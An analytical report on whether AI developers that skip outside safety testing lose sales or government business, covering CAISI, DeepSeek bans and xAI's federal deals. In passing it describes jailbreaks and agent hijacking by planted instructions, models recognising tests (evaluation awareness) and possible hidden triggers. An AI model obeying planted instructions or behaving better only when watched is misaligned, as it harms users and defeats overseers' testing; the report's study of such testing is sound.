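# Market and government penalties for frontier AI developers that avoid external safety testing

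## What outside testing is, who has gone without it, and what counts as a penalty

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and China's DeepSeek. Before releasing a model, some of these developers give people who do not work for them access to test its safety, for example by checking whether it could help someone break into a computer network or grow a virus. This is external pre-deployment testing, or outside testing for short.

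Most outside testing is voluntary. A few laws now affect it, but developers can generally release a model without it. Abstention means releasing a frontier model with little or no outside testing.

Whether developers face penalties for avoiding external testing matters to people who hope that voluntary testing will last. Testing takes staff time, can delay a release, and may reveal embarrassing problems. Developers have a reason to accept these drawbacks if governments and customers avoid untested models. Otherwise, companies that submit to testing are at a disadvantage to less careful rivals.

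### How an outside test works

The developer first gives the testers access, usually to a near-final version of the model. To learn what the model could do if misused, testers want a version without its safeguards, because they can't tell how capable a model is if it refuses every dangerous request. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) noted in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed.

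A model's score can differ greatly depending on whether it is tested with its safeguards. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce crashes and write working attacks for known software flaws. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at zero on CyberGym because it refused every task. (A system card is a developer's public document on a model's capabilities, risks and tests; a model card is a shorter version.) A month later, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) instead used figures from other developers' system cards for versions without safeguards, and listed the same Claude model at 78.1%.

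Testers check whether a model has dangerous skills. In the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, test-takers have to find the fault in a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 got 60% of the questions right, compared with about 22% for human experts. Testers also try to get around a model's safeguards, using prompts designed to make it answer requests it would otherwise refuse. This is known as red-teaming.

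The hardest tests to design measure what a model tends to do on its own, such as lying or working against its operators. In MASK, a widely used test of lying, the tester puts the model in a situation where a lie would be useful and records its answer, then asks separately what it believes. An answer that contradicts the stated belief counts as a lie. Developers also run many of these tests on their own models, so outside testers are often useful more because they have no product to sell than because they bring new tests.

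After testing, the testers tell the developer what they found. The developer may fix problems and may summarise the findings in its system card. Some testers also publish their own account. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer still decides whether and when to release the model.

### Who the testers are

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers. It announced the first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported in *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. The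 agreements let CAISI evaluate models before public release, in classified settings if needed, and continue studying them afterward. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST.

In autumn 2026 the centre changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name was in use by 12 October, when Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials were to move there. "CAISI" below means the centre under either name. NIST sets out the centre's remit in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It prioritises testing for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, and also has the centre guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary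 regulation" abroad.

CAISI is also small and unsettled. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described a centre with $10 million a year, no permanent head and staff whom officials had asked to report informally to the White House. CAISI had also stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why. The halt in publication may matter most for penalties, because customers can learn that a developer has an agreement with CAISI but often can't find out how a given model did. In those cases, they can reward or punish a developer only for whether its models were tested.

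Britain's counterpart to CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute, has roughly eight times the budget. The best-known testers outside government are METR and Apollo Research. METR, an American nonprofit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research, a British organisation, looks for deception and "scheming", which means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Commercial firms such as Scale AI also test models.

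### Tests that do not count

Several other activities go by the name of testing, and confusing them with outside testing before release would spoil the comparison between developers.

A bank or government department may run an acceptance test before putting a model to work, to check whether it is accurate enough and whether it leaks confidential data. The buyer does this for its own purposes, often long after release, and a developer with an excellent record of outside testing can still fail. A developer that loses a sale this way loses it because of how the model performed in that job, not because it avoided outside safety testing.

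Outsiders also test models after release, with or without the developer's help. This is easiest with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Chinese company Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026, and CAISI then published an assessment of it. A bad result can hurt a developer, but the harm comes from what the testers found, which an earlier test might also have found.

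Not every measurement by an outsider concerns safety. In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI thanks 14 organisations for running benchmarks or sharing results, and most of their work measured coding, office tasks or engineering design. A safety test written by outsiders also counts as internal testing if company staff run it. Meta's own scientists ran PropensityBench, a safety test from university researchers and Scale AI, before the company released its Muse Spark model in April 2026, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*.

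### The record, developer by developer

Most of the evidence about which developers have had outside testing comes from what they choose to publish. A developer can have a model tested without disclosing it, so a lack of reported testing does not prove that none took place.

xAI's Grok 4 shows how far apart the two can be. The company released it in July 2025 with no system card at all, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, though it said it had run internal evaluations. Anyone compiling a record that week would have entered "none reported". Then, in the Grok 4 card dated 20 August, xAI cited "third-party testing" that put the model's ability to carry out a complete cyberattack below that of a human professional. So someone outside had tested it. xAI gave neither the tester's name nor the date of the work, which leaves open whether Grok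 4 had any outside testing before its release.

It is also unclear whether outsiders tested the later Grok models. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, mentions no outside tester but calls the company's safety testing "largely similar" to Grok 4's, which could mean either that outsiders tested the model or that they did not. In its risk framework of 31 December, xAI (2025) wrote that it works with government bodies, non-governmental organisations and private testing firms, but this general statement does not establish whether any particular model was tested externally.

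The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) is xAI's clearest account of outside testing. Outside evaluators received an early version of the model, tried to break its refusals with a focus on catastrophic risks, and audited it for deception and scheming. Even here, xAI does not name the evaluators or report what they found.

xAI went back to reporting no outside safety tester for Grok 4.5 in July. It had signed its agreement with CAISI two months earlier, so it is quite possible that CAISI tested the model. For Grok 4.6, in August, xAI gave unnamed evaluators a version without restrictions and wrote that they "corroborated" its own results on hacking ability, again without saying when the testing took place. Scale AI supplied one further safety figure, on refusals of radiological and nuclear requests. xAI appears to allow some outside testing but disclose very little about it.

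Meta's case is different because its gap is in government testing. In June 2026 it was the only major US developer that had not agreed to federal testing, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Apollo Research did test a near-launch version of Meta's Muse Spark, and found the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had seen, meaning that the model often recognised it was in a test. This is a problem for outside testing in general, since a model that knows it is being watched may behave better than it otherwise would. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* says the company's follow-up found an effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them related to dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch.

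DeepSeek comes closest to simply going without outside testing. Its paper on R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025, gives scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge but mentions no outside safety tester. A research paper isn't expected to cover everything a system card does, so this omission is somewhat weaker evidence that no outside testing took place than the same omission by xAI would be.

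Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, have had models tested externally before release. By the end of 2024, the US and UK AI safety institutes had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release and published the results. OpenAI also reported that METR and Apollo Research had tested o1.

| Model | Release or card | Outside safety testing before release |
| --- | --- | --- |
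| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (Anthropic) | October 2024 | Reported: US and UK institutes |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Reported: US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | None reported |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Hacking test by an unnamed party, date unknown |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | November 2025 | None reported |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | April 2026 | Reported: unnamed parties, on refusals and deception |
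| Muse Spark (Meta) | April 2026 | Reported: Apollo Research; no federal agreement |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | July 2026 | None reported |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | August 2026 | Hacking test by unnamed parties, date unknown |

Avoiding outside testing is therefore a matter of degree, at least among the American companies. Any penalty for xAI or Meta is at most evidence of how developers are penalized for thin, undisclosed or non-governmental testing.

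### What counts as a penalty

A penalty for abstention is a cost that a developer bears because outside testing is missing, and that it would escape by having the testing done. Lost sales, lost government business, fines, bans and political pressure could all qualify. But developers lose business for all sorts of reasons, and a company that skips outside testing may well have other habits that put customers off. Each case that follows therefore faces the same three questions:

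1. Was missing testing the stated or likely reason for the cost?
2. How large was the cost beside the developer's business?
3. Would having the tests done have removed it?

The best evidence of why a government or customer acted against a developer is a document, such as a ban order, a contract term or a letter to the company. The reason given can be a pretext, and often there is no document at all. When there is none, the timing helps, as does how the same government or customer treated developers whose models had been tested, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. If those two were treated similarly despite their testing, it is hard to believe that testing would have spared other developers.

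The size of a penalty is hard to judge because some losses are never reported, such as a potential customer who never gets in touch. Still, a loss that is tiny relative to a company's revenue is unlikely to change how it releases models, whatever caused the loss.

Suppose an invented developer, Larkfield AI, has revenue of $2 billion a year. A hospital group cancels a contract worth $6 million a year because Larkfield has no outside safety tests to show and stores patient records in a country where the group's regulator forbids it. The case passes the first question because the group gave missing testing as a reason in its cancellation letter. The loss is 0.3% of Larkfield's revenue. The case fails the third question, so the loss is not a penalty for avoiding outside testing, because the hospitals would have left over the record storage even if Larkfield had been tested.

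If the servers were not a factor and the hospitals offered to come back as soon as an outside tester had examined the model, the $6 million would be a true penalty. It might still be too small to persuade Larkfield to arrange the test. If testing would delay the company's next release by two weeks, at a cost of $10 million in sales, Larkfield would be $4 million better off in the first year by staying untested.

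## Government bans on DeepSeek's apps, and what happened to its use

DeepSeek reported no outside safety testing of R1, which it released on 20 January 2025, and within days governments were telling their staff not to use it. By late 2026 the US government had ordered its civilian agencies to remove every DeepSeek product from their systems. The officials behind these orders mostly objected to where DeepSeek's data goes, rather than to the missing safety tests. In this respect DeepSeek is much like the invented Larkfield AI, whose hospital customers would have left anyway over its record storage.

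A ban's effect depends on how people use DeepSeek. Prompts go to servers in China when people use the company's app or website, or connect other software to its API (the interface through which programs send requests to a model). But DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so a company can run a model on its own computers or rent it from an American cloud provider without sending prompts to DeepSeek. Most early bans stopped only the first kind of use.

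### The first bans

Italy acted fastest against the public app. On 28 January 2025 its data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected, why, and whether they stored it in China. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this reply wholly inadequate, and on 30 January it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

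Italy's competition authority later took up a complaint more closely related to safety, that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its answers could be false. The authority closed the case in January 2026 after the company committed to better warnings, and it did not require outside testing.

On 31 January 2025, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told government agencies and critical infrastructure operators not to use DeepSeek, because the service sends data abroad and could leak it. The premier confirmed a full ban for government departments on 3 February. A day later, the head of Australia's Department of Home Affairs issued a binding direction requiring federal bodies to remove "DeepSeek products, applications and web services" from their systems and devices and prevent anyone from reinstalling them, because the department judged the security risk unacceptable. Australians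 could still use the app at home.

South Korea is the most informative case, because its ban ended. Several ministries blocked DeepSeek on work computers in early February. The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, then found problems with how the app shared data, and DeepSeek agreed to suspend new downloads from 15 February. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had transferred users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent, and had passed users' prompts to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek stopped passing on the prompts and revised its privacy policy for Korean users, and the app became available to download again on 28 April. DeepSeek had fixed enough of the privacy problems the regulator raised for the restriction on the public app to end.

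The Czech government banned DeepSeek from the state administration on 9 July 2025. Its cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, gave unusually specific reasons: weak protection of data in transit, the amount of data the service collects, and Chinese laws that oblige companies to cooperate with the state. NÚKIB exempted DeepSeek's open models if people run them locally with no connection to the company's servers. This is strong evidence that the ban was motivated by data security rather than safety testing, because officials could still use the same model, with the same lack of outside safety testing, as long as no data reached DeepSeek.

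In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their German stores, again over transfers of data to China.

American agencies acted in the same weeks, at first individually. The Navy was first, telling personnel on 24 January 2025 not to use DeepSeek in any capacity because of "security and ethical concerns" about the model's origin and use. NASA followed on 31 January, and its chief AI officer said the reason was that DeepSeek's servers were outside the United States. Bureaus of the Commerce Department told staff in March to keep DeepSeek off government equipment. Texas banned it from state devices on 31 January, and states including New York, Tennessee and Virginia followed, as listed in The Express Tribune's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026).

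The Navy's wording is the vaguest. Its "ethical concerns" more naturally refer to the model's "origin", though they could also include its behaviour. The Navy wrote four days after R1 came out, when nobody could have learned much about how the model had been tested.

| Order | Date | What it covers | Main stated reason | DeepSeek's weights on other companies' servers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
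| US Navy | 24 January 2025 | Any use by personnel | Security and ethics of the model's origin and use | Apparently banned |
| Italy (privacy regulator) | 30 January 2025 | DeepSeek's processing of Italian users' data | Privacy law | Allowed |
| Taiwan | 31 January to 3 February 2025 | Government agencies and critical infrastructure | Data leaving for China | Unclear |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Federal systems and devices | Security risk | Unclear |
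| South Korea (privacy regulator) | 15 February to 28 April 2025 | New downloads of the app | Privacy law | Allowed |
| Czech Republic | 9 July 2025 | State administration | Data handling and Chinese law | Allowed if run locally |
| US Homeland Security | 24 July 2026, public in October | Civilian agencies' purchases and systems | Data reaching China; possible flaws in the models | Banned |

### The federal order of 2026

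Members of Congress tried to replace the agency bans with a general one. The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, introduced in February 2025, would have removed the app from federal devices. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced that June, would have kept agencies from using any AI made in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A product could have come off the bill's list of banned AI if its maker showed that it was free of a foreign adversary's control, but not by passing a safety test.

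Neither bill had become law on its own by the end of 2025, but Congress partly achieved their aims that December through defence and intelligence legislation. One provision required the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and another addressed the use of DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

Defence procurement rules also restrict other Chinese developers through a list of "Chinese military companies". A July 2026 contracting memo, *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), tells Pentagon contracting officers to treat Alibaba, the maker of the Qwen models, as one of these companies for nearly all purposes while a court case over one statute continues. The designation concerns Alibaba's alleged military ties.

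The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) covered civilian agencies in an order dated 24 July 2026 and made public on 19 October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives the fullest account. The order requires agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates immediately, and to remove DeepSeek's products and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations" from their systems. It does not apply to national security systems.

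The third-party clause makes the order much broader than most of the 2025 bans. If an American contractor builds a coding assistant on DeepSeek's weights and runs it in Virginia, no data goes to China, but an agency using it still has to remove it. Enforcement will be difficult because an agency may not know which model is inside a product it bought. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes tracking these products as a major challenge. The order does not cover private or personal use.

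Agencies can ask for an exception within 60 days if they have a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical part of their mission, and can propose other ways to reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides. It is unclear from DHS's notice how the 60 days are counted, but if they ran from July, the window closed on 22 September, almost a month before the public learned of the order.

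DHS used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Congress wrote for suspect suppliers of any technology. An inter-agency council assesses a supplier and recommends what to do. Crowell's *Off the Supply Chain* explains that one of three authorities can then issue an order: DHS for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for its own, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup software, received the first such order in 2025.

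Under the law, a company has 30 days to respond to the council's recommendation and can appeal to a federal court in Washington within 60 days of notice of an order, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. In principle, DeepSeek could include outside test results in its response. But the council judges supply-chain risk, so the results would help only where that risk comes from the model itself.

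### Would safety tests have lifted the bans?

Passing an external safety test would not have prevented most of the orders against DeepSeek, because a test can't change which country's courts and intelligence services have power over its servers. NASA and Taiwan would have objected even if DeepSeek had earned a perfect score. The regulators in Italy and South Korea were enforcing privacy law, and South Korea's partial reversal shows that they wanted DeepSeek to comply with it.

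Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, tried something similar to external safety testing. From 2017 it let outsiders inspect its source code and moved much of its customer data to Switzerland. The US government banned sales of its software anyway in 2024, largely because the Russian state could still pressure the company. Kaspersky had offered more openness than an AI safety test involves, and had also addressed where its data was stored, so I see little reason to expect that DeepSeek would be treated better if it were tested.

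The DHS order is a harder case because DHS also objected to the models themselves, saying they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Most of its reasons concern data: DeepSeek's servers are in China, the Chinese state has broad powers over private companies' infrastructure, and prompts from government staff could reveal useful intelligence. Only the concern about malware and vulnerabilities still applies to the contractor's coding assistant in Virginia, since no data leaves the country. An outside test could provide some evidence about that risk.

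It is doubtful that more external testing would have helped DeepSeek much. Testers can scan the files for malicious code and try many attacks on the model, but they can't prove that a model with billions of parameters has no hidden behaviour that some unknown phrase would trigger. Outsiders had also already tested DeepSeek's models by the time DHS acted and had found serious weaknesses, so more testing would have helped only if it had led the company to fix them.

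The order also appears to be part of a wider conflict with China. A Reuters story in the Express Tribune lists it alongside bans on new Chinese drones and consumer routers, and a planned vote to stop Chinese laboratories from testing electronics for the American market. The planned vote reflects US objections to Chinese testers, so a safety report from a Chinese institute would presumably have done little to help DeepSeek. Gonzalez (2026), in *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies*, connects the order to American companies' complaints about distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale. Bot Mutiny noted that DHS did not cite the advisory, but it is unlikely to have improved officials' view of DeepSeek.

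DeepSeek probably had very little government business to lose. Its app is free, so the company loses no subscription revenue when a civil servant deletes it. Paid use would have brought in some revenue. Suppose an agency has 10,000 staff, each of whom sends a model 5 million tokens a month (a token is a word or part of a word) and gets 1 million back. At the list prices of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the company's main model of spring 2026, the agency would pay about $1.5 million a year. A few dozen agencies of that size would bring in significant revenue for a Chinese developer, but DeepSeek had no realistic prospect of winning them, whether or not its models had been externally tested.

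### What the US government found when it tested Chinese models

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, after all the foreign bans described above. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. CAISI tested the DeepSeek models after their release, but its results suggest what earlier tests might have found.

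The most worrying results were about security. In the hijacking tests, CAISI gave AI agents a task to carry out for a user and planted instructions meant to divert them. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the American frontier models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In a simulated environment, some of the hijacked agents sent phishing emails or handed over login details. CAISI also made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

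DeepSeek's models were also less capable. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models were four times as likely as the American ones to repeat misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party.

The evaluation attracted criticism, some of it deserved. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and announced that "American AI dominates". CAISI was following an instruction in President Trump's AI Action Plan to study Chinese models, so the government had chosen the target before any testing. Eric Hartford, who releases modified open-weight models, objected in October 2025 that CAISI had found no backdoor or spyware in DeepSeek's weights, and that the risks of sending data to DeepSeek's app don't apply to people who run the model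 themselves. He was right about the second point, which is also why the Czech exemption exists.

A more technical objection is that the comparison may not have been on equal terms. A company that serves a model to the public can add filters that catch dangerous requests, while a downloaded model has only the refusals it learned in training. If testers compare a filtered American service with an unfiltered Chinese model, part of the gap comes from the filters. CAISI weakened this objection by including gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, among the four, but an average across several American models doesn't show how gpt-oss did on its own. Still, a gap between 94% and 8% is so large that some of it would probably remain in a fairer comparison. The conclusion about cost has held up less well. CAISI reported in 2025 that one American model did similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek's best,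 but seven months later it found that the advantage had mostly reversed.

That later finding comes from CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May. According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI placed it about eight months behind the frontier, using some tests that are not public and so are harder to train for. CAISI had also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it is less open to the charge of picking the ones where DeepSeek did badly.

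To get a single figure from many benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and the chance rises as the model gets better or the task gets easier. CAISI fits the ability and difficulty numbers to all the results together, then rescales them so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point lead gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so it would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

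CAISI's page on V4 gives no results for safeguards or hijacking. The best comparison for those is with Z.ai, another Chinese developer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) was more favourable than its first report on DeepSeek. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, choosing the most effective for each situation, and none worked. When an automated system kept generating new attacks, the model resisted for longer than other open-weight models, but not for as long as closed American ones.

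GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. It refused most openly criminal requests, even with a jailbreak, but none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on known flaws in browser software with no stated criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. This time CAISI disclosed the comparison's limits. It ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers, tested the American ones with their public safeguards on, and warned that Z.ai's own service might behave differently.

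These mixed results make CAISI's work harder to dismiss as propaganda, since CAISI credited a Chinese model with resisting hijacking. Testing also has a limit for open-weight models. CAISI pointed out that anyone who runs the weights can remove the refusals, so even an excellent safeguards score describes only the model as released.

CAISI has since moved faster. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They tested the model on a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.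 It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

The two institutes finished testing before the weights were due to be released, when Moonshot could in theory still have withheld them. With an open-weight model, this may be the last point at which a test can affect what the public gets. Britain's AISI had separately tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks, and planned to run the same kind of test on Kimi K3 once it could download the weights.

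The newest Chinese model on NIST's list of CAISI's work is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released on 14 August 2026. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai.

### Use kept growing

CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. This growth suggests that customers did not care much about missing safety tests, or even about bad results. The figure is limited evidence, though, because DeepSeek was little known before R1 and so started from a low base, and a download may come from a hobbyist who tries the model once or a company that serves it to a million people.

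Traffic data support the same conclusion. OpenRouter lets developers use hundreds of models from different companies through one account. With the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, it studied about 100 trillion tokens of this traffic, mostly from the year to November 2025. Chinese open-weight models rose from 1.2% of weekly use in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks, and averaged about 13%. DeepSeek handled more tokens than any other open-weight developer. OpenRouter's customers are developers who compare models, so these shares are probably well above those in the whole market, but that doesn't easily explain the rise.

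Public usage data for 2026 cover Chinese open-weight models as a group better than they cover DeepSeek alone. In June, GLM-5.2 was among the ten most-used of more than 400 models on OpenRouter, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). In *Two Loops*, written for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) found that by March developers had published over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on the sharing site Hugging Face, more than for any other model family. DeepSeek may have lost some users to these Chinese rivals, which also publish little about outside safety testing.

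Investors were not put off either. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, and by mid-July it was worth $65 billion. Its revenue had doubled every year since 2022, reaching $105 million in 2025. CAISI recorded that Z.ai published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's safeguards or resistance to hijacking. Many things affect a share price, and GLM-5.2's coding ability surely mattered most here, but the ninefold rise is evidence against a market penalty.

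Price is the usual explanation for this growth. Luong wrote that Chinese developers charge far less than their global competitors for high-end products, and Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*, described cost as central to GLM-5.2's appeal. The price advantage appears to depend heavily on the task. CAISI compared the cost of completing the same tasks with DeepSeek V4 Pro and with GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

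The price lists show why the range is so wide. Per million tokens, V4 costs $1.74 for new input, $0.0145 for input it has recently processed and stored, and $3.48 for output. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, costs $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50. For a job with a million tokens of input and 100,000 of output, V4 costs $2.09 and GPT-5.4 mini $1.20 if all the input is new. If 90% of the input is stored from earlier steps, as often happens when an agent works on one long task, V4 costs $0.54 and GPT-5.4 mini $0.59. V4's price advantage would be much bigger against the most powerful American models, which cost far more per token.

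Openness matters separately from price. A bank that downloads the weights can keep its data in-house, adapt the model, and go on using it if the developer disappears or changes its terms. It can also test the model itself, which makes up for some of the missing outside tests. Luong described a feedback loop in which wide use produces improved versions, which attract more users. But openness can't be the whole explanation, because Meta's open-weight Llama models lost ground over the same period. Developers seem to have wanted models that were open, cheap and good, and in 2025 and 2026 the Chinese companies were releasing most of them. For many buyers, that combination outweighed the lack of outside safety tests.

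### How much the bans cost DeepSeek

DeepSeek might have grown even faster without the bans. The number of people covered puts a limit on their direct effect. The US government has a little over 2 million civilian employees, between 1 and 2% of American workers. If they would otherwise have used DeepSeek as much as other workers, the federal order removed about that share of its American use at work. Including state and local government raises the figure to about 15%, but only some states have bans, and most of these apply to official devices, so the true share is much lower.

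The bans may also have deterred people they did not cover, including companies that blocked DeepSeek on their own networks. Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's market share, published in January 2026, were 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia, and low in North America and Western Europe, where many of the bans are. This pattern would probably look similar without any bans, because American AI services are restricted or unavailable in China, Belarus and Russia, and people in the West had ChatGPT before they had heard of DeepSeek.

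My best guess is therefore that the bans noticeably reduced use of DeepSeek's own app in a few countries but had very little effect on use of its weights.

The federal order could change the second part of that. According to Mondaq, contractors whose contracts contain the relevant clause must watch for such orders and make reasonable inquiries into whether they use the banned products. A software company that sells to both agencies and private customers may find it simpler to drop DeepSeek's weights entirely than to maintain two versions of its product. DeepSeek would then lose private users who had no objection to it, and an outside safety test would not bring them back while the order stood.

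## xAI's contracts with the US government

Elon Musk's xAI is a better test than DeepSeek of whether a government will reject a developer over limited safety testing, because xAI is American and the objections about Chinese servers and law do not apply. It has disclosed little outside testing of its models, and its chatbot, Grok, has caused two international scandals. Yet between July 2025 and August 2026, xAI won a Pentagon award, a government-wide sales deal, access to classified systems and a place on the military's main AI platform.

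### Four deals in fourteen months

Federal staff were using Grok before any of these deals. Reuters' *Exclusive-Musk’s DOGE expanding his Grok AI in U.S. government, raising conflict concerns* (May 2025) reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team Musk then led, was using Grok to analyse government data. The concerns at that stage were about privacy and Musk's conflict of interest.

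On 8 July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, posted a string of antisemitic messages on Musk's social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The next day xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. On 14 July xAI won its first large government award, when the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to help the military use AI agents (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). xAI launched a product line called Grok for Government the same day (Mathews 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*).

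The $200 million is a ceiling, and the Pentagon may spend far less. It initially committed just under $2 million to OpenAI's contract, which it signed a month earlier. Reports of xAI's award do not give the amount the Pentagon later paid. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and had revenue of $18.6 billion in 2025, according to Gizmodo. Even the full $200 million would be only about 1% of that revenue.

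All four companies' contracts had the same ceiling. Anthropic and OpenAI had a record of outside testing by then and xAI had reported none, so outside testing seems to have brought no advantage. Politics doesn't fully explain xAI's inclusion, because President Trump had fallen out with Musk that summer and threatened to cancel the contracts of Musk's companies.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government, was slower. Its OneGov programme negotiates software deals that any agency can use. GSA met with xAI on 4 June 2025 but left it out in August, when it approved OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as suppliers. FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* cites a Wired report that xAI had been in line for a similar deal until Grok's antisemitic posts.

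According to Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved*, Josh Gruenbaum, the head of GSA's purchasing arm, emailed staff late that month that Grok had to go back on the list of suppliers "ASAP per the WH" (White House). GSA announced the deal on 25 September. Agencies could buy Grok 4 and a faster version for 42 cents per agency until March 2027, 18 months later. xAI also promised to provide engineers to help agencies set up the models.

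GSA's hesitation is a rare case of a US agency withholding business from xAI over Grok's behaviour, and it cost the company very little. If the 24 largest federal agencies had all bought Grok at the OneGov price, xAI would have received $10.08. Later sales could be worth far more. *Procure xAI Grok Enterprise through GSA OneGov*, a page by the reseller Carahsoft, gives a list price of $360 a year per licence, so a contract for all two million or so federal civilian employees would be worth around $720 million a year before discounts. A delay of less than two months probably did little to hurt xAI's chances of winning such business.

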